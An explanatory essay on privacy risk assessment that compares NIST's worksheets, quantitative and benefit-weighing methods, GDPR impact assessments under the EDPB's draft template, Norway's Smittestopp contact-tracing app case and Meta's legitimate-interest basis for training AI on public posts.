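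Adding scores for different kinds of harm is also a problem. Balsa asks what it would mean to add a loss of trust of 7 to a loss of autonomy of 5 and get 12. The two harms might overlap or make each other worse, and there is no evidence that a 5 for lost dignity is as bad as a 5 for lost liberty. Balsa calls the calculation "conceptually and mathematically incorrect".

This criticism applies most to the total and to close rankings. If one data action is both more likely to cause harm and worse in every respect than another, any sensible scale will rank it higher. A company could still use the worksheets to find its most obvious problems, and Balsa accepts that assessments may be useful for brainstorming. But a limit would have to be a particular number on the scale, and the particular numbers are the least reliable part of the scoring.

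### Harm to the company in place of harm to people

All four impacts in the weather company's table are costs to the company. NIST concedes that harm to individuals may be hard to assess, and lets organisations consider their own costs "in lieu of or in addition to" that harm. So the company can complete the worksheet without estimating how bad discrimination would be for the person affected.

One argument for this approach is that organisations already know how to manage fines, lost customers and damaged reputations, as NIST (2025) explains in a draft of its updated Privacy Framework. Connecting people's problems to those costs puts privacy on a level with the other risks that a board considers. Managers who would ignore a concern about dignity may well take the risk of a lawsuit seriously.

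But the connection only works when harm to people also harms the company. Suppose the company hires a public relations firm, and the analyst lowers the reputation score for loss of trust from 7 to 2. The total falls from 152 to 122, although people's location histories are no safer. Or suppose the analyst realises that people who are refused insurance will probably never learn why and so are unlikely to sue, and lowers the lawsuit score from 9 to 2. The score for discrimination then falls from 50 to 36.

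Throughout the worksheets, Balsa finds "sites of discretion", points where an organisation can bend the result to suit itself. NIST doesn't define privacy, so the organisation can choose a narrow definition. It can also decide who counts as typical. A leaked location history might be a nuisance for most users of the weather app, but it could be fatal for an atypical user, such as someone hiding from a violent former partner.

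The organisation also draws the boundary of the system it assesses. Balsa's example is a news website that lets an advertising network track its readers with a cookie, a small file that the reader's browser stores. A record of visits to one news site looks harmless, but the network combines it with records from many other sites, which makes the data valuable to advertisers and a threat to readers. Even inside one system, scoring items separately can hide their combined effect. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, showed that date of birth, gender and ZIP code rarely identify anyone separately, but that together they could single out up to 87% of individuals.

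Any method of assessing risk involves choices like these, but they are a bigger problem here because a self-interested organisation makes them and hardly anyone can check them. Because there are no actuarial models of privacy harm, an auditor who doubts the score of 2 for discrimination would probably have to redo the whole assessment. Balsa worries that companies whose interests conflict with privacy will use the worksheets for "performative compliance", completing an assessment without protecting anyone. The concern extends beyond the worksheets, because much modern privacy regulation relies on organisations to assess themselves under light supervision.

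### Medical confidentiality and other norms

Balsa has another objection, which would apply even if the scores were sound. It draws on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where people share it, such as a hospital, school or workplace. Those norms usually exist because they help the setting serve its purpose. Patients tell doctors embarrassing things because doctors keep them secret, and doctors make better diagnoses as a result.

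Doctors could instead assess the risk of disclosing each fact separately. In Balsa's example, a suspicious employer offers to pay a doctor to reveal that an employee has the flu. The disclosure would seldom do the patient much harm, so the doctor decides that the benefits outweigh the risk. Many individual disclosures would pass this test, but patients who knew that doctors worked this way would tell them less.

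The doctor's calculation left out the damage to patients' trust in doctors, as a defender of weighing could point out. But a single disclosure does so little of that damage that a busy doctor would round it down to zero, and so would the next doctor. The rule of confidentiality prevents this because doctors don't recalculate for every patient. It works somewhat like a limit, but it excludes a kind of disclosure rather than a level of risk, so nobody has to estimate a probability to apply it.

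Balsa suggests that such norms result from a long, informal risk assessment, in which societies learned by trial and error which flows of information served them well. If so, an organisation should need strong reasons to depart from a norm, but the norm could still be wrong. Balsa grants that some norms reflect the interests of powerful groups, and that new technologies often have no settled norms. For example, people expect a weather app to know where they are today, but there is hardly any tradition about what a company may do with ten years of their location history. Many users would probably object if an insurer got that history. The analyst can record such expectations in Worksheet 2, but they are only one factor in the scoring, and a company can decide that they matter little.

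### A public body to set the level

Balsa argues that organisations should not decide for themselves how much privacy risk is acceptable, just as chemical plants are not allowed to decide how much they may pollute. The US Environmental Protection Agency sets mandatory standards for drinking water and air quality, but no agency sets comparable ones for privacy risk. Balsa proposes that an independent body under democratic authority, such as a data protection regulator, set acceptable levels of risk and oversee them. Organisations could then assess their own operations against those levels.

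Balsa isn't sure that a fixed limit would work, since there are still no good models of privacy harm. Two inspectors who measure the lead in a glass of water will get roughly the same answer. But if a regulator set a maximum score of 150 on NIST's worksheets, the weather company could get under it by lowering its reputation score for loss of trust from 7 to 6, which would reduce its total from 152 to 146. The regulator would first need a measure that companies can't adjust so easily. Without one, it might do better to prohibit particular uses, as the confidentiality rule does.

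### A tolerance of the organisation's own

One reply to Balsa is that the worksheets have a place for a limit. In Worksheet 1 the organisation states its risk tolerance, so the weather company could write that it will drop any operation that scores above 150. Its plan scores 152, so it would then have to blur the locations or give up the plan.

NIST does address how much risk is too much, but its answer is weak. The 2025 draft defines risk tolerance as the level of risk "acceptable to organizations", and the risk here falls mostly on the app's users. Companies in Norway's offshore oil industry also choose their own limits, but they at least have to express them as a probability of something definite. A company filling in Worksheet 1 could just write "low".

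Other assessment forms contain the same question with little more guidance on how to answer it. The Future of Privacy Forum (2021), a think tank in Washington, asks "What is your organization's risk tolerance for data privacy?" in a workshop draft for smart-city projects. The question follows others about which laws apply and how mature they are, but an organisation can't look up its risk tolerance in the same way.

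### Estimating losses instead of scoring them

A tolerance would mean more if risk were measured in units that people understand. In *Quantitative Privacy Risk Analysis* (2021), Cronk and Shapiro adapt Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a method that companies use for cybersecurity, to measure risks to individuals. They criticise NIST's ten-point scales as arbitrary and replace them with estimates of how often a violation will happen in a year and how serious it will be.

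They work out the frequency from four factors: how many opportunities someone has to violate people's privacy, how motivated they are to try, how capable they are, and how difficult the safeguards make it. Suppose the weather company shares 100,000 location histories a year. If the other firm's staff try to identify the people behind 1% of them, they make 1,000 attempts. If 30% succeed, they identify 300 people. Blurring the locations might cut the success rate to 5%, so they would identify 50.

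These numbers can be compared in a way that 152 and 93 cannot, since 300 people is six times as many as 50. Cronk and Shapiro put a range on each factor instead of a single figure, and have a computer simulate the year thousands of times or more to show how widely the result could vary. The company could then set a limit such as "no more than a 5% chance of exposing over 100 people a year".

Cronk and Shapiro's way of measuring severity deals with part of Balsa's complaint about hidden harm, because they count the violation itself as a harm even if the victim never finds out. The American retailer Target, for example, inferred from customers' purchases that they were pregnant and sent them advertisements for baby products. It later mixed these with other advertisements so that family members were less likely to guess, but it went on using the data in the same way. On NIST's worksheets, the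 disguise would lower the score by reducing the damage to Target's reputation. Cronk and Shapiro would still count the use of the data as a violation. They rate its severity by how aware people are of what is happening, how much they benefit and how freely they consent. They count consequences such as lost money or time separately, each in its own unit, because they think it wrong to put a price on something like years in prison.

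The method has its own weaknesses. The company can count the histories it shares, and it could hire a team to test how many people the team can identify, but the 1% for motivation is close to a guess. Cronk and Shapiro admit that the severity ratings are subjective, and suggest surveying the people affected. They also count a benefit only when it goes to the person whose privacy is at stake, so the result doesn't change if the city uses the histories to improve bus routes for everybody else.

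Cronk and Shapiro also say that they have not addressed how an organisation should set its risk tolerance, and that there has been little research on it. Transport companies have long put numbers on injuries and deaths, but most companies have never thought about their effects on people in this way. According to NIST's *Risk Assessment Tools* page, a later version of Cronk and Shapiro's spreadsheet, from March 2022, includes a way to calculate the organisation's tolerance and compares the residual risk with it. A company that uses it can therefore find that a risk is too high, but the company still sets the tolerance. Cronk and Shapiro have largely fixed the arithmetic, and their method could support a public limit if a regulator set one.

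### Adding the benefits

In October 2014, while NIST was still developing its approach to privacy risk, the Future of Privacy Forum sent it a method for weighing benefits. The method, by Jules Polonetsky, Omer Tene and Joseph Jerome, is an appendix to the Forum's *Public Comments, NIST Privacy Engineering Workshop* (2014). An organisation first identifies the nature of the benefit, who receives it and how large it is, and combines these into a "raw value". It then discounts that value by the probability that the benefit will happen and compares the result with the residual privacy risk.

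The method comes with an invented example, a free fitness app that tracks diet, exercise and sleep.

| Who benefits | Benefit | Likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Better information about their own health | High |
| Community | Healthier, more active people | Moderate |
| Organisations | Savings on health plans | Moderate |
| Society | Better-informed research and funding | Low |

The company's chief executive also claims that the data could one day extend life expectancy by up to 40 years. It is sensible to discount such claims by their probability. If the chance is one in a million, the expected gain is about 21 minutes of life per person, and if it is one in a thousand, about two weeks. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, so an optimistic company can inflate the benefit as easily as it can play down the harm.

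The organisation then places the project on a grid. High risk with a small benefit means stop, low risk with a large benefit means go, and the other two combinations mean maybe. This improves on the worksheets because it can reject a project and can give the advertiser and the city different results. Sharing detailed location histories with an advertiser would probably be a stop, and sharing them with the city a maybe. But the method doesn't define the boundary between low and high. Polonetsky, Tene and Jerome say there are "no definitive rules" on how much benefit is enough. They say only that an organisation must do more than assert a benefit but need not prove it beyond any doubt.

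They are more definite that it matters who decides. Privacy specialists can't judge whether a medical project is likely to succeed, so an organisation may need something like an institutional review board, the kind of committee that approves research on human subjects. Such a board has at least five members with varied backgrounds. A company might instead use an internal committee, an outside advisory board or input from regulators. Any of these could make the benefit figures harder to inflate, although a board is a weaker safeguard if the company appoints it.

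A year before the method appeared, Paul Ohm, a law professor, argued in *The Underwhelming Benefits of Big Data* (2013) that enthusiasts, including Tene and Polonetsky in earlier work, exaggerated the benefits of analysing large datasets. Ohm accepts that some of the benefits are large and will save lives, but examines a favourite success story, Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches for symptoms to detect flu outbreaks a week or two before the official system. As far as Ohm could tell, the project had produced a set of coloured maps and a scientific paper. The maps were coarse, which protected privacy but made them of little use, and Ohm doubted that anyone had ever avoided a flight because of them. The project also overestimated the 2012–13 flu season. But the head of flu surveillance at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said that she looked at Google Flu Trends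 all the time.

Ohm suggests three rules for judging such benefits. The first separates benefits that need personal data from those that don't, such as improvements in manufacturing. The second gives more credit to research in institutions with a record of protecting people, such as hospitals with ethics review. The third distinguishes public benefits from private gains. Ohm also examines an example from Tene and Polonetsky, who had praised researchers for using search logs to show that two common drugs interact dangerously. The researchers had already found the interaction in a government database of side effects, and the search logs only confirmed it. The benefit to weigh against the intrusion is therefore the value of the confirmation, not of the whole discovery. This reasoning could improve any weighing method. The weather company, for example, should count only what the city gains from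 detailed histories over what it would learn from blurred ones.

Tene answered in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He wrote that confirming a hypothesis is also worthwhile, and that the government database was itself an example of big data. His larger question was who should decide which benefits are worthwhile. If privacy regulators ranked medical research above fraud detection, they would end up regulating commerce, research and security as well. This is a good reason to involve experts from other fields, but not to leave the ranking to the company that wants the data. The Future of Privacy Forum's method also requires a ranking, because it begins by assessing the nature and size of the benefit.

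### The Privacy Framework of December 2026

On 8 December 2026, NIST (2026) released the final version 1.1 of its Privacy Framework, the broader guide that the worksheets accompany. The draft of April 2025 contains more about benefits than Balsa found in the worksheets. According to the draft, a risk assessment helps an organisation weigh the benefits of using data against the risks and choose among four responses. The organisation can reduce the risk "to an acceptable degree", accept it, share it with others, or avoid it, which includes deciding to "forego or terminate the data processing".

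NIST tells organisations that they may refuse a data operation, but not when they must. The draft has no numerical limit, and each organisation sets its own risk tolerance. Even that is optional, because organisations choose which of the framework's outcomes to pursue, and NIST discourages the idea that anyone can "comply" with the framework. NIST also gives privacy notices and consent forms as an example of sharing risk with individuals. A user who taps "agree" in the weather app would therefore take on part of the risk, probably without knowing it.

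NIST allows this flexibility because it thinks no single approach to privacy suits everyone, as dignity and autonomy are not fixed quantities. The framework is for organisations of every size and sector, and a limit that suited a hospital would make little sense for a weather app. But NIST could suggest limits for particular kinds of operation, or ask each organisation to set and publish its risk tolerance before it sees the score, so that outsiders could object.

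The final version doesn't seem to have moved toward a limit on risk. Data Governance Signal's *NIST finalises Privacy Framework 1.1* lists a new section on enabling innovation through privacy risk management among the main changes, but no such limit. NIST also moved two appendices to its website, including the one that explained how to multiply likelihood by impact in the draft.

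## European impact assessments and Norway's contact-tracing app

An American company can choose whether to use NIST's worksheets and how much risk to tolerate, but the European Union leaves organisations less choice. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires a written impact assessment before any data operation that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. If the risk is still high after safeguards, the organisation has to consult a regulator, which can forbid the operation. The GDPR doesn't set a numerical threshold for "high", and the organisation makes the first judgment itself.

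Under a 1995 directive, European organisations had to notify regulators of most data operations in advance, and regulators checked the risky ones, according to *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026), a guide on a marketing news site. The GDPR abolished the notices and made the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, responsible for assessing its own plans.

### When the law requires an assessment

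Article 35 of the GDPR lists three kinds of operation that always need an assessment. The first is extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing credit. The second is large-scale use of health data, criminal records or other sensitive data. The third is large-scale monitoring of public places, for example with a network of cameras.

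For anything else, the controller has to judge whether a high risk is likely. In 2017 European regulators published nine criteria for this, including highly personal data, large scale, combined datasets, vulnerable people and innovative technology. An operation that meets two usually needs an assessment, and sometimes one is enough. The weather company from the NIST example would meet two if it shared its users' location histories, because location is highly personal and the app has many users. It would meet a third if the other firm combined the histories with its own files. Each national regulator also publishes a list of operations that need an assessment.

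These criteria only settle whether the controller has to write an assessment. An operation could meet all nine and still be legal.

The controller must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and seek the views of the people whose data it processes "where appropriate". It must review the assessment when the risk changes. A controller that skips a required assessment or consultation can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

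### Where the benefits count

An assessment must describe the operation and its purposes, judge whether the operation is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out the safeguards. Benefits count mainly in judging necessity and proportionality, which is separate from scoring the risks.

In March 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted a draft standard form for assessments. Its companion guide, EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), describes both tests. An operation is necessary if it achieves its purpose and is the least intrusive way of doing so. The controller should provide evidence, for example on the alternatives it considered and how well they would work.

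The health agency from the first example could publish its patient records, restrict access to them, or publish synthetic data. If its purpose is to let researchers find out how common a disease is in each region, and synthetic data can do that, neither of the other options is necessary. The agency can rule them out without estimating any benefits in dollars. If the purpose is to follow how individual patients responded to a drug over ten years, synthetic data may be too inaccurate. Restricted access is then the least intrusive option that works, and full release is still unnecessary.

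The result therefore depends on how the agency words its purpose. An agency that wanted to publish everything could state its purpose as making the records available to everyone, which only full release achieves. The result also depends on how well an alternative has to work before it counts. The explainer refers to an "appropriate or required level", which the controller usually has to decide.

The proportionality test offers some protection against controllers that word their purpose to suit themselves. Even if an operation passes the necessity test, its disadvantages for people's rights must not outweigh its advantages. This weighing uses no common unit or probabilities, but the controller must discuss the benefits and give evidence for them. Controllers that rely on their "legitimate interests" as a legal basis face another balancing test, as in the dispute over Meta's use of public posts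 to train AI.

It isn't entirely clear whose benefits count. The explainer mentions benefits to the people in the data, to the organisation and to society, but the form itself, EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), leaves out benefits to the organisation. This could matter a lot to the weather company. If it sells location histories to an advertiser, its own revenue may be the largest benefit, and if that revenue doesn't count, there might be little to weigh against the intrusion.

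### Risks when everything works as designed

Many risk assessments concentrate on failures, such as a hacker stealing a file or an employee emailing it to the wrong person. The explainer also requires the controller to list risks that exist even when the system works as designed and everyone follows the rules. For example, if the weather company's contract lets an insurer use the histories to set prices, a user who often visits a cancer clinic may pay more.

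The chance of this kind of harm may be close to 100%, so encryption and access controls do little to reduce it. The controller has to change the design, for example by not sharing the histories with insurers. The weather company could have recorded the same problem under discrimination in NIST's catalogue, but it would have had no separate place to ask whether the design itself caused the problem.

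The controller then rates every risk, whether it comes from the design or from an accident. The EDPB lets controllers use any method, but expects most to multiply likelihood by severity on scales of two to five levels. These scales have the same weakness as NIST's, because the numbers are only ranks. With five levels for each, a harm that is almost certain but trivial scores 5 × 1 = 5, and so does one that is very rare but could kill someone.

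A footnote in both documents addresses that case. If the potential harm is severe enough, the controller may treat the risk as unacceptable, however unlikely the harm is. This is the closest the EDPB comes to a fixed limit. Like the rule of medical confidentiality, it requires no estimate of probability, but the EDPB doesn't say how severe the harm must be. The word "may" lets the controller go ahead with useful operations that the footnote could otherwise rule out, such as a women's shelter keeping its clients' new addresses, where a leak could be fatal.

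For ordinary risks, the template has a field where the controller states its "risk acceptance levels". These are limits that the organisation sets for itself, like the risk tolerance in NIST's Worksheet 1.

### The duty to consult

Unlike NIST's method, the GDPR specifies what a controller must do if it cannot bring a high risk down. Article 36 requires it to consult the regulator before it starts the operation. The article's wording is awkward because it refers to a risk that would be high "in the absence of measures" to reduce it, which could cover almost every operation that needs an assessment. The recitals are clearer, calling for consultation when the controller cannot reduce a high risk with the technology available and at a reasonable cost. The EDPB's template likewise refers to residual risk.

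The regulator has eight weeks to give written advice if it thinks the operation would break the GDPR, and can take six more if the case is complex. It can also use its other powers, including a temporary or permanent ban. If it does not reply in time, it can still intervene later.

The regulator has to decide whether the operation would be illegal. A high residual risk doesn't by itself make it illegal, and the regulator could allow a risky operation with large benefits, subject to conditions. It could also reject an operation with a moderate risk because a less intrusive one would work just as well. British nuclear inspectors, too, decide many cases individually, but they start from numerical boundaries, which the data protection regulator doesn't have.

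At the end of the EDPB's template, the controller ticks one of four boxes.

| Decision | When it applies |
| --- | --- |
| Approved | The residual risks are acceptable, and no national law requires consultation |
| Conditionally approved | The operation may start once it meets the listed conditions |
| Consultation | The residual risks are still high and the controller does not want to give up, or national law requires consultation |
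| Rejected | The controller must abandon the operation |

The explainer lists several grounds for rejection, including unacceptable risks and failing any of the required tests. This gives controllers the explicit option to reject that Balsa found missing from NIST's worksheets. But the controller ticks the box itself, and the template doesn't require it to explain why. It would be better to require an explanation, at least for approvals, since a regulator who later doubts the decision will want to know the reasons.

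Organisations do not have to use the template. According to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), national regulators will either adopt it as their only form or align their own forms with it after a public consultation, which closed on 9 June 2026. The European Banking Federation's *EBF response to the European Data Protection Board's consultation on its Template* (2026) called the draft overly complex and duplicative, and said parts of it went beyond Article 35. CEDPO (2026), a confederation of data protection officers' associations, welcomed a common form but noted that the quality of the analysis matters more than the form. After the deadline, Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA* reported that the EDPB was reviewing the responses and would adopt a final version. The EDPB doesn't appear to have published one yet, and a wider reform of the GDPR is pending.

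### How often the answer is no

It is hard to find out how often an assessment leads to consultation or rejection. The GDPR does not require controllers to publish their assessments, and a company that drops a project at this stage has little reason to announce it. Regulators can count the consultations they receive, but that count leaves out every controller that wrongly judged its residual risk acceptable.

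Controllers have a reason to make that mistake. Consultation can delay a project by up to 14 weeks and may end in a ban, while rating a risk "medium" has no immediate consequences. Rijo mentions FC Barcelona, the football club, which rated 14 of 17 risks as low and still received a fine under Article 35. Such cases show that controllers can misjudge their own plans, but not how often they do, because the cases come to light only when a regulator checks. If the template becomes standard, regulators could learn much more by requiring controllers to report which of the four boxes they ticked.

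### The industry view of residual risk

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a data policy think tank with corporate members, wants residual risk itself to be judged against the benefits. Under the EDPB's approach, the benefits can justify an operation in the proportionality test, but they don't lower the residual risk, so a very useful operation with a high residual risk still has to go to the regulator.

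Suppose a hospital wants to combine patient files to detect cancers early, and a vitamin company wants to combine similar files to target its advertising. After safeguards, each project would still have a 1% chance of exposing thousands of diagnoses. If that risk counts as high, both have to consult the data protection authority before they start. If benefits could offset residual risk, the hospital might conclude that its risk was acceptable and start at once. Some cancers would grow during a 14-week wait, and a process that looks only at the risks of going ahead can overlook the harm caused by a delay or refusal.

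However, patients face the same 1% chance that their diagnoses will leak whichever organisation holds the files. Calling the hospital's risk lower because its benefits are large confuses risk with benefit, which the proportionality test is meant to compare. It also removes the outside check when the decision depends most on the controller's own estimate of the benefits. The vitamin company would presumably also find that its advertising greatly benefited people's health. The regulator can consider the hospital's benefits during the consultation, so a faster procedure for urgent projects would solve most of the problem without letting controllers exempt themselves from consultation.

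### Smittestopp

Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR. On 16 April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the Norwegian Institute of Public Health (FHI in Norwegian) launched an app called Smittestopp, or "infection stop". Use was voluntary and open to anyone aged 16 or over.

The app continuously recorded the phone's GPS position and used Bluetooth to detect other phones that had the app. About once an hour it uploaded both kinds of data to central cloud storage, where they stayed for up to 30 days. When a user tested positive, FHI's system would look up the person's phone number, find the phones that had been within two metres for at least 15 minutes, and text their owners. FHI also wanted to use anonymised data about everyone's movements to see how well restrictions such as school closures were working. Users could not choose to take part in only the contact tracing or only this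 analysis.

FHI updated its impact assessment as the project went on. The version FHI approved on 24 May, *DPIA smittesporing* (2020), gives three reasons for storing the data centrally. Comparing the records of two phones gave a more accurate estimate of whether their owners had been in close contact. Warnings could go out faster because nobody had to wait for the infected person to upload data. The study of movements also needed the data in one place. FHI concluded that the benefit to society substantially exceeded the possible disadvantages for users.

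The assessment also contains a table of privacy risks. These are four of its 14 rows.

| What could happen | Likelihood | Consequence | Risk level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The app's usefulness does not justify the intrusion, especially if fewer than 60% of people use it | Moderate | Large | Medium |
| Storing the data on people's phones would have achieved the purpose with less risk to privacy | Moderate | Large | Medium |
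| Information about people under threat gets out and endangers their lives | Moderate | Very large | Medium |
| The app collects information it does not need | Small | Large | Low |

Proportionality depends on whether the app's usefulness justifies the intrusion, and necessity depends partly on whether local storage would have been enough. FHI answered both questions in the app's favour elsewhere in the document, but here it scored them as risks, alongside leaks and misuse. This makes it possible to accept a moderate chance that the app is unlawful as another medium risk. The EDPB's 2026 template separates these questions from the risk scores.

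The row about people under threat is the kind of case the EDPB's footnote covers, since the harm could be death. FHI advised people with secret addresses not to install the app, and the warning system stopped if the infected person had a secret address. Even so, a single risk level of "medium" is a poor description of a moderate chance of endangering somebody's life.

On 13 April, three days before the launch, FHI's acting deputy director accepted the residual risk. FHI judged that, with its safeguards, the app posed no high risk to users and that it therefore did not need to consult the regulator under Article 36. It had not asked users for their views because there was no time. The health ministry had asked the regulator for advice, but no formal consultation took place.

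A consultation might have badly delayed the app. If FHI had asked on 13 April and the regulator had taken its full eight weeks, the answer would have come on 8 June, after the first wave of infections had passed. FHI could reasonably have thought that too slow in an emergency. In the end, the regulator told FHI on 12 June that it intended to ban the app.

### The regulator's decision

Norway's data protection regulator, Datatilsynet, started checking the app soon after its launch, and on 19 May it asked FHI for evidence that the app was useful. It gave its conclusions on 12 June in *Varsel om vedtak om midlertidig forbud mot å behandle personopplysninger* (2020), a notice that it planned a temporary ban. By then, the case for the app had changed in several ways.

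| | FHI's plan or the position at the start | June 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take-up | 60% of the population | 592,924 active users, just under 14% of people over 16 |
| Infection | Spreading, with some sources unknown | An estimated 50 to 550 infected people in the country |
| Warnings | Automatic and nationwide by early June | Only in three test municipalities |
| Study of movements | Ready by mid-May | No working system for analysing or anonymising the data |
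| Alternatives to central storage | Few good ones | A Bluetooth system from Google and Apple, and Bluetooth-only apps in at least 13 EU countries |

Low take-up harms contact tracing more than it may seem, because the app can record a meeting only if both people use it. If users are spread evenly through the population, the share of meetings recorded is the take-up rate squared. At 60% take-up the app would catch 36% of meetings (0.6 × 0.6), and at 14% it would catch about 2%.

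There were also very few infections left to trace. If infection was equally common among users and non-users, 14% take-up means between 7 and 77 infected people had the app. FHI could compare the app's results with manual tracing for only 28 people. Several of them were already in quarantine or known to the local tracing team, so FHI saw no point in sending text messages. It also had too little data to improve the method for recognising close contacts.

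The study of movements needed far fewer users. A group of experts that the health ministry appointed to review the app's code thought that 10% of the population could be enough, and the app had more than that. But FHI had no system to analyse the data, so after nearly two months of collecting location records from hundreds of thousands of people, it had no results on movements to report to the regulator. More users would have solved the problem with contact tracing but not this one.

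Meanwhile, the intrusion had not shrunk. Datatilsynet considered that the intrusion happens when the app collects the data, whether or not anybody uses them later. A user in a town with no infections still gave the state a continuous record of where they went. In the 2026 explainer's terms, this risk comes from the design itself, so better security would not remove it.

Datatilsynet also thought that FHI had failed to show that GPS was strictly necessary for tracing contacts. Guidance from the EDPB and the World Health Organization advised against using location, and the apps in other countries suggested that Bluetooth was enough. FHI had replied that Bluetooth alone could not show how long a contact lasted, although its own app logged the start and end of each Bluetooth contact. The expert group gave a better reason for using both. Sleeping phones and varying signal strength make Bluetooth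 unreliable, and combining it with GPS could partly make up for that. The group thought that local storage had become a realistic alternative by May, but that nobody yet knew how well it would work. The apps in other countries are therefore weaker evidence that Bluetooth was enough, because launching an app does not prove that it catches many contacts.

FHI had also pointed out that the EDPB allowed central systems. Datatilsynet said that FHI had misunderstood the guidance, which allows a central server to receive data only after a user has tested positive and agreed to upload them. Smittestopp uploaded all users' data every hour.

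FHI had counted users' right to see their own data as a safeguard, but the online service for this had not worked since the launch, and FHI had no manual alternative. Datatilsynet treated this as a breach of the GDPR and as further support for its view that the intrusion was disproportionate.

In its notice, Datatilsynet called the intrusion "no longer" proportionate, given the low infection rate, the low take-up and the design of the app. It said it might reach a different view if infections rose drastically, if FHI documented greater usefulness, or if FHI changed substantial parts of the app. As in the health agency's choice, the answer changed although the operation had not, because the benefit had fallen and a less intrusive alternative had appeared. A fixed limit on intrusion would have either blocked the app in April, when the case for it was strongest, or still allowed it in June.

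The case suggests a use for a different kind of limit, a minimum level of usefulness. FHI wrote in its risk analysis that only sufficient usefulness could justify the app, and recommended reassessing it as more became known. But it set no cut-off below which the movement data would no longer be useful, so no result would have obliged it to stop. FHI could have announced at the launch that it would pause collection if, say, fewer than 30% of people were using the app after a month. Anyone could have checked that figure, unlike most estimates of privacy risk.

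### The health institute's case

FHI stopped collecting data on 16 June and began deleting what it had, but it disagreed with the regulator's reasoning. In FHI's *NIPH stops collection of personal data in Smittestopp* (2020), its director-general, Camilla Stoltenberg, said that the decision would weaken Norway's preparedness. The country had no vaccine, no effective treatment and no immunity in the population, and FHI would lose time in developing and testing a tool it might need in the next outbreak. In its formal reply, according to DataGuidance's *Norway* (2020), FHI called the app crucial at all stages of the epidemic.

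FHI had also argued that it was too early to judge the app, because the low infection rate, which the regulator counted against it, was why testing had taken so long. People had downloaded the app 1.6 million times, so FHI saw more interest than the number of active users suggested. It also argued that manual tracing depends on an infected person's memory, whereas an app could find the stranger who sat behind them on a bus. The first analyses were starting to arrive, and they showed people keeping less distance from one another from around 10 May, which was useful to know while Norway was lifting its restrictions.

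The argument about preparedness has some force. A test that looks only at the present situation would tend to reject anything whose value lies in a future emergency, such as a smoke alarm. Expected net benefit handles this more easily than the proportionality test, because it includes the chance that the emergency will come. If collecting everyone's movements for a month does 10 units of harm, and a working app would provide 100 units of benefit in a month of heavy infection, collection is worthwhile once the chance of such a month is above 10%. Neither FHI nor Datatilsynet offered figures of this kind.

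But the app could only have this value if it worked, and FHI didn't need everybody's location to find out whether it did. The expert group had advised FHI to finish checking the app before offering it outside the test municipalities, and suggested using data from volunteers. FHI could also have asked people to keep the app installed without collecting any data, as it did after the notice. It could therefore have had most of the preparedness with far less intrusion, which answers much of its argument without anyone having to predict the next wave. The analysis of distances is harder to replace, though the experts thought phones could summarise such data and add statistical noise before uploading it.

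Datatilsynet then adopted the temporary ban. IAPP's *Norwegian DPA adopts temporary data processing ban for contact tracing app* gives the regulator's reasons as the failure to minimise data and the lack of choice for users.

### The second app

In December 2020, when infections were much higher again, Norway launched a new app under the same name, built on Google and Apple's system. Phones exchange random codes by Bluetooth and keep them, and there is no central record of where people have been or whom they have met. According to FHI's *Privacy policy* for the app, its only purpose is to warn people who have been near an infected user, and it relies on users' consent. An infected user decides whether to send the warning.

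The new design met the regulator's main objections and supports the view that tracing contacts did not require GPS or central storage. But FHI could not use the new app to study how the population moved, which was the first app's other purpose. Whether the new app was a less intrusive way to achieve the same purpose therefore depends on whether that purpose is tracing contacts or studying movement.

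## Meta's use of public posts to train AI in Europe

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began training AI on Europeans' public posts in May 2025 without asking for their consent. It relied on a part of the GDPR that lets an organisation use personal data for its own purposes, as long as the interests of the people the data is about do not outweigh them. The organisation does this weighing itself, so Meta judged an operation it stood to gain from, while any harm would fall mostly on the people who had written the posts or appeared in them.

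### Three conditions for using data without consent

An organisation needs at least one of six legal bases to use personal data under the GDPR. One is consent, and another is a "legitimate interest" of the organisation or of somebody else. Legitimate interest suits cases where asking for consent would defeat the purpose, such as a shop checking its orders for stolen credit cards.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interests, which the board finalised on 10 November, set three conditions that an operation must meet. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and present, so a hope that the data will be useful one day is not enough. The operation must be necessary, in much the same sense as in an impact assessment, so it fails if a less intrusive method would work just as well. The interests, rights and freedoms of the people in the data must not override the organisation's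 interest. The organisation should assess all three conditions and record its assessment before the operation starts.

Under the balancing test, an operation fails only if people's interests override the organisation's, so it can go ahead if the two are evenly matched. British nuclear operators face a stricter rule, under which they must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Since nobody measures the two sets of interests in a common unit, a company can easily judge them evenly matched when its users would think the deal was bad for them.

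### What belongs on each side

In September 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the lead regulator for many technology companies with European headquarters in Ireland, asked the EDPB how the test applies to AI models. The EDPB answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which gives general guidance and does not rule on Meta's plan.

The first condition is easy for an AI company to meet, since the EDPB gives developing a chatbot as an example of a legitimate interest. For necessity, the EDPB says regulators should pay particular attention to the amount of personal data. Much therefore depends on weighing the company's interest against the possible harms. The EDPB accepts that a model can also benefit the people whose data is used, which counts on the company's side. The harms depend on the kind of data, the context and what may happen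 later.

People's reasonable expectations also matter. Most of the details the EDPB tells regulators to consider could support either side in Meta's case.

| Detail | In Meta's favour | Against Meta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the data were public | Most are public posts, photos and comments | Some are people's exchanges with Meta's AI |
| People's relationship with the company | Most have an account, so Meta can notify them | Some only appear in a friend's photo |
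| What people knew when they posted | Meta announced its plan in 2024 | Many posts are years older |
| Kind of data | Holiday photos and opinions about football | Posts about an illness or a divorce |
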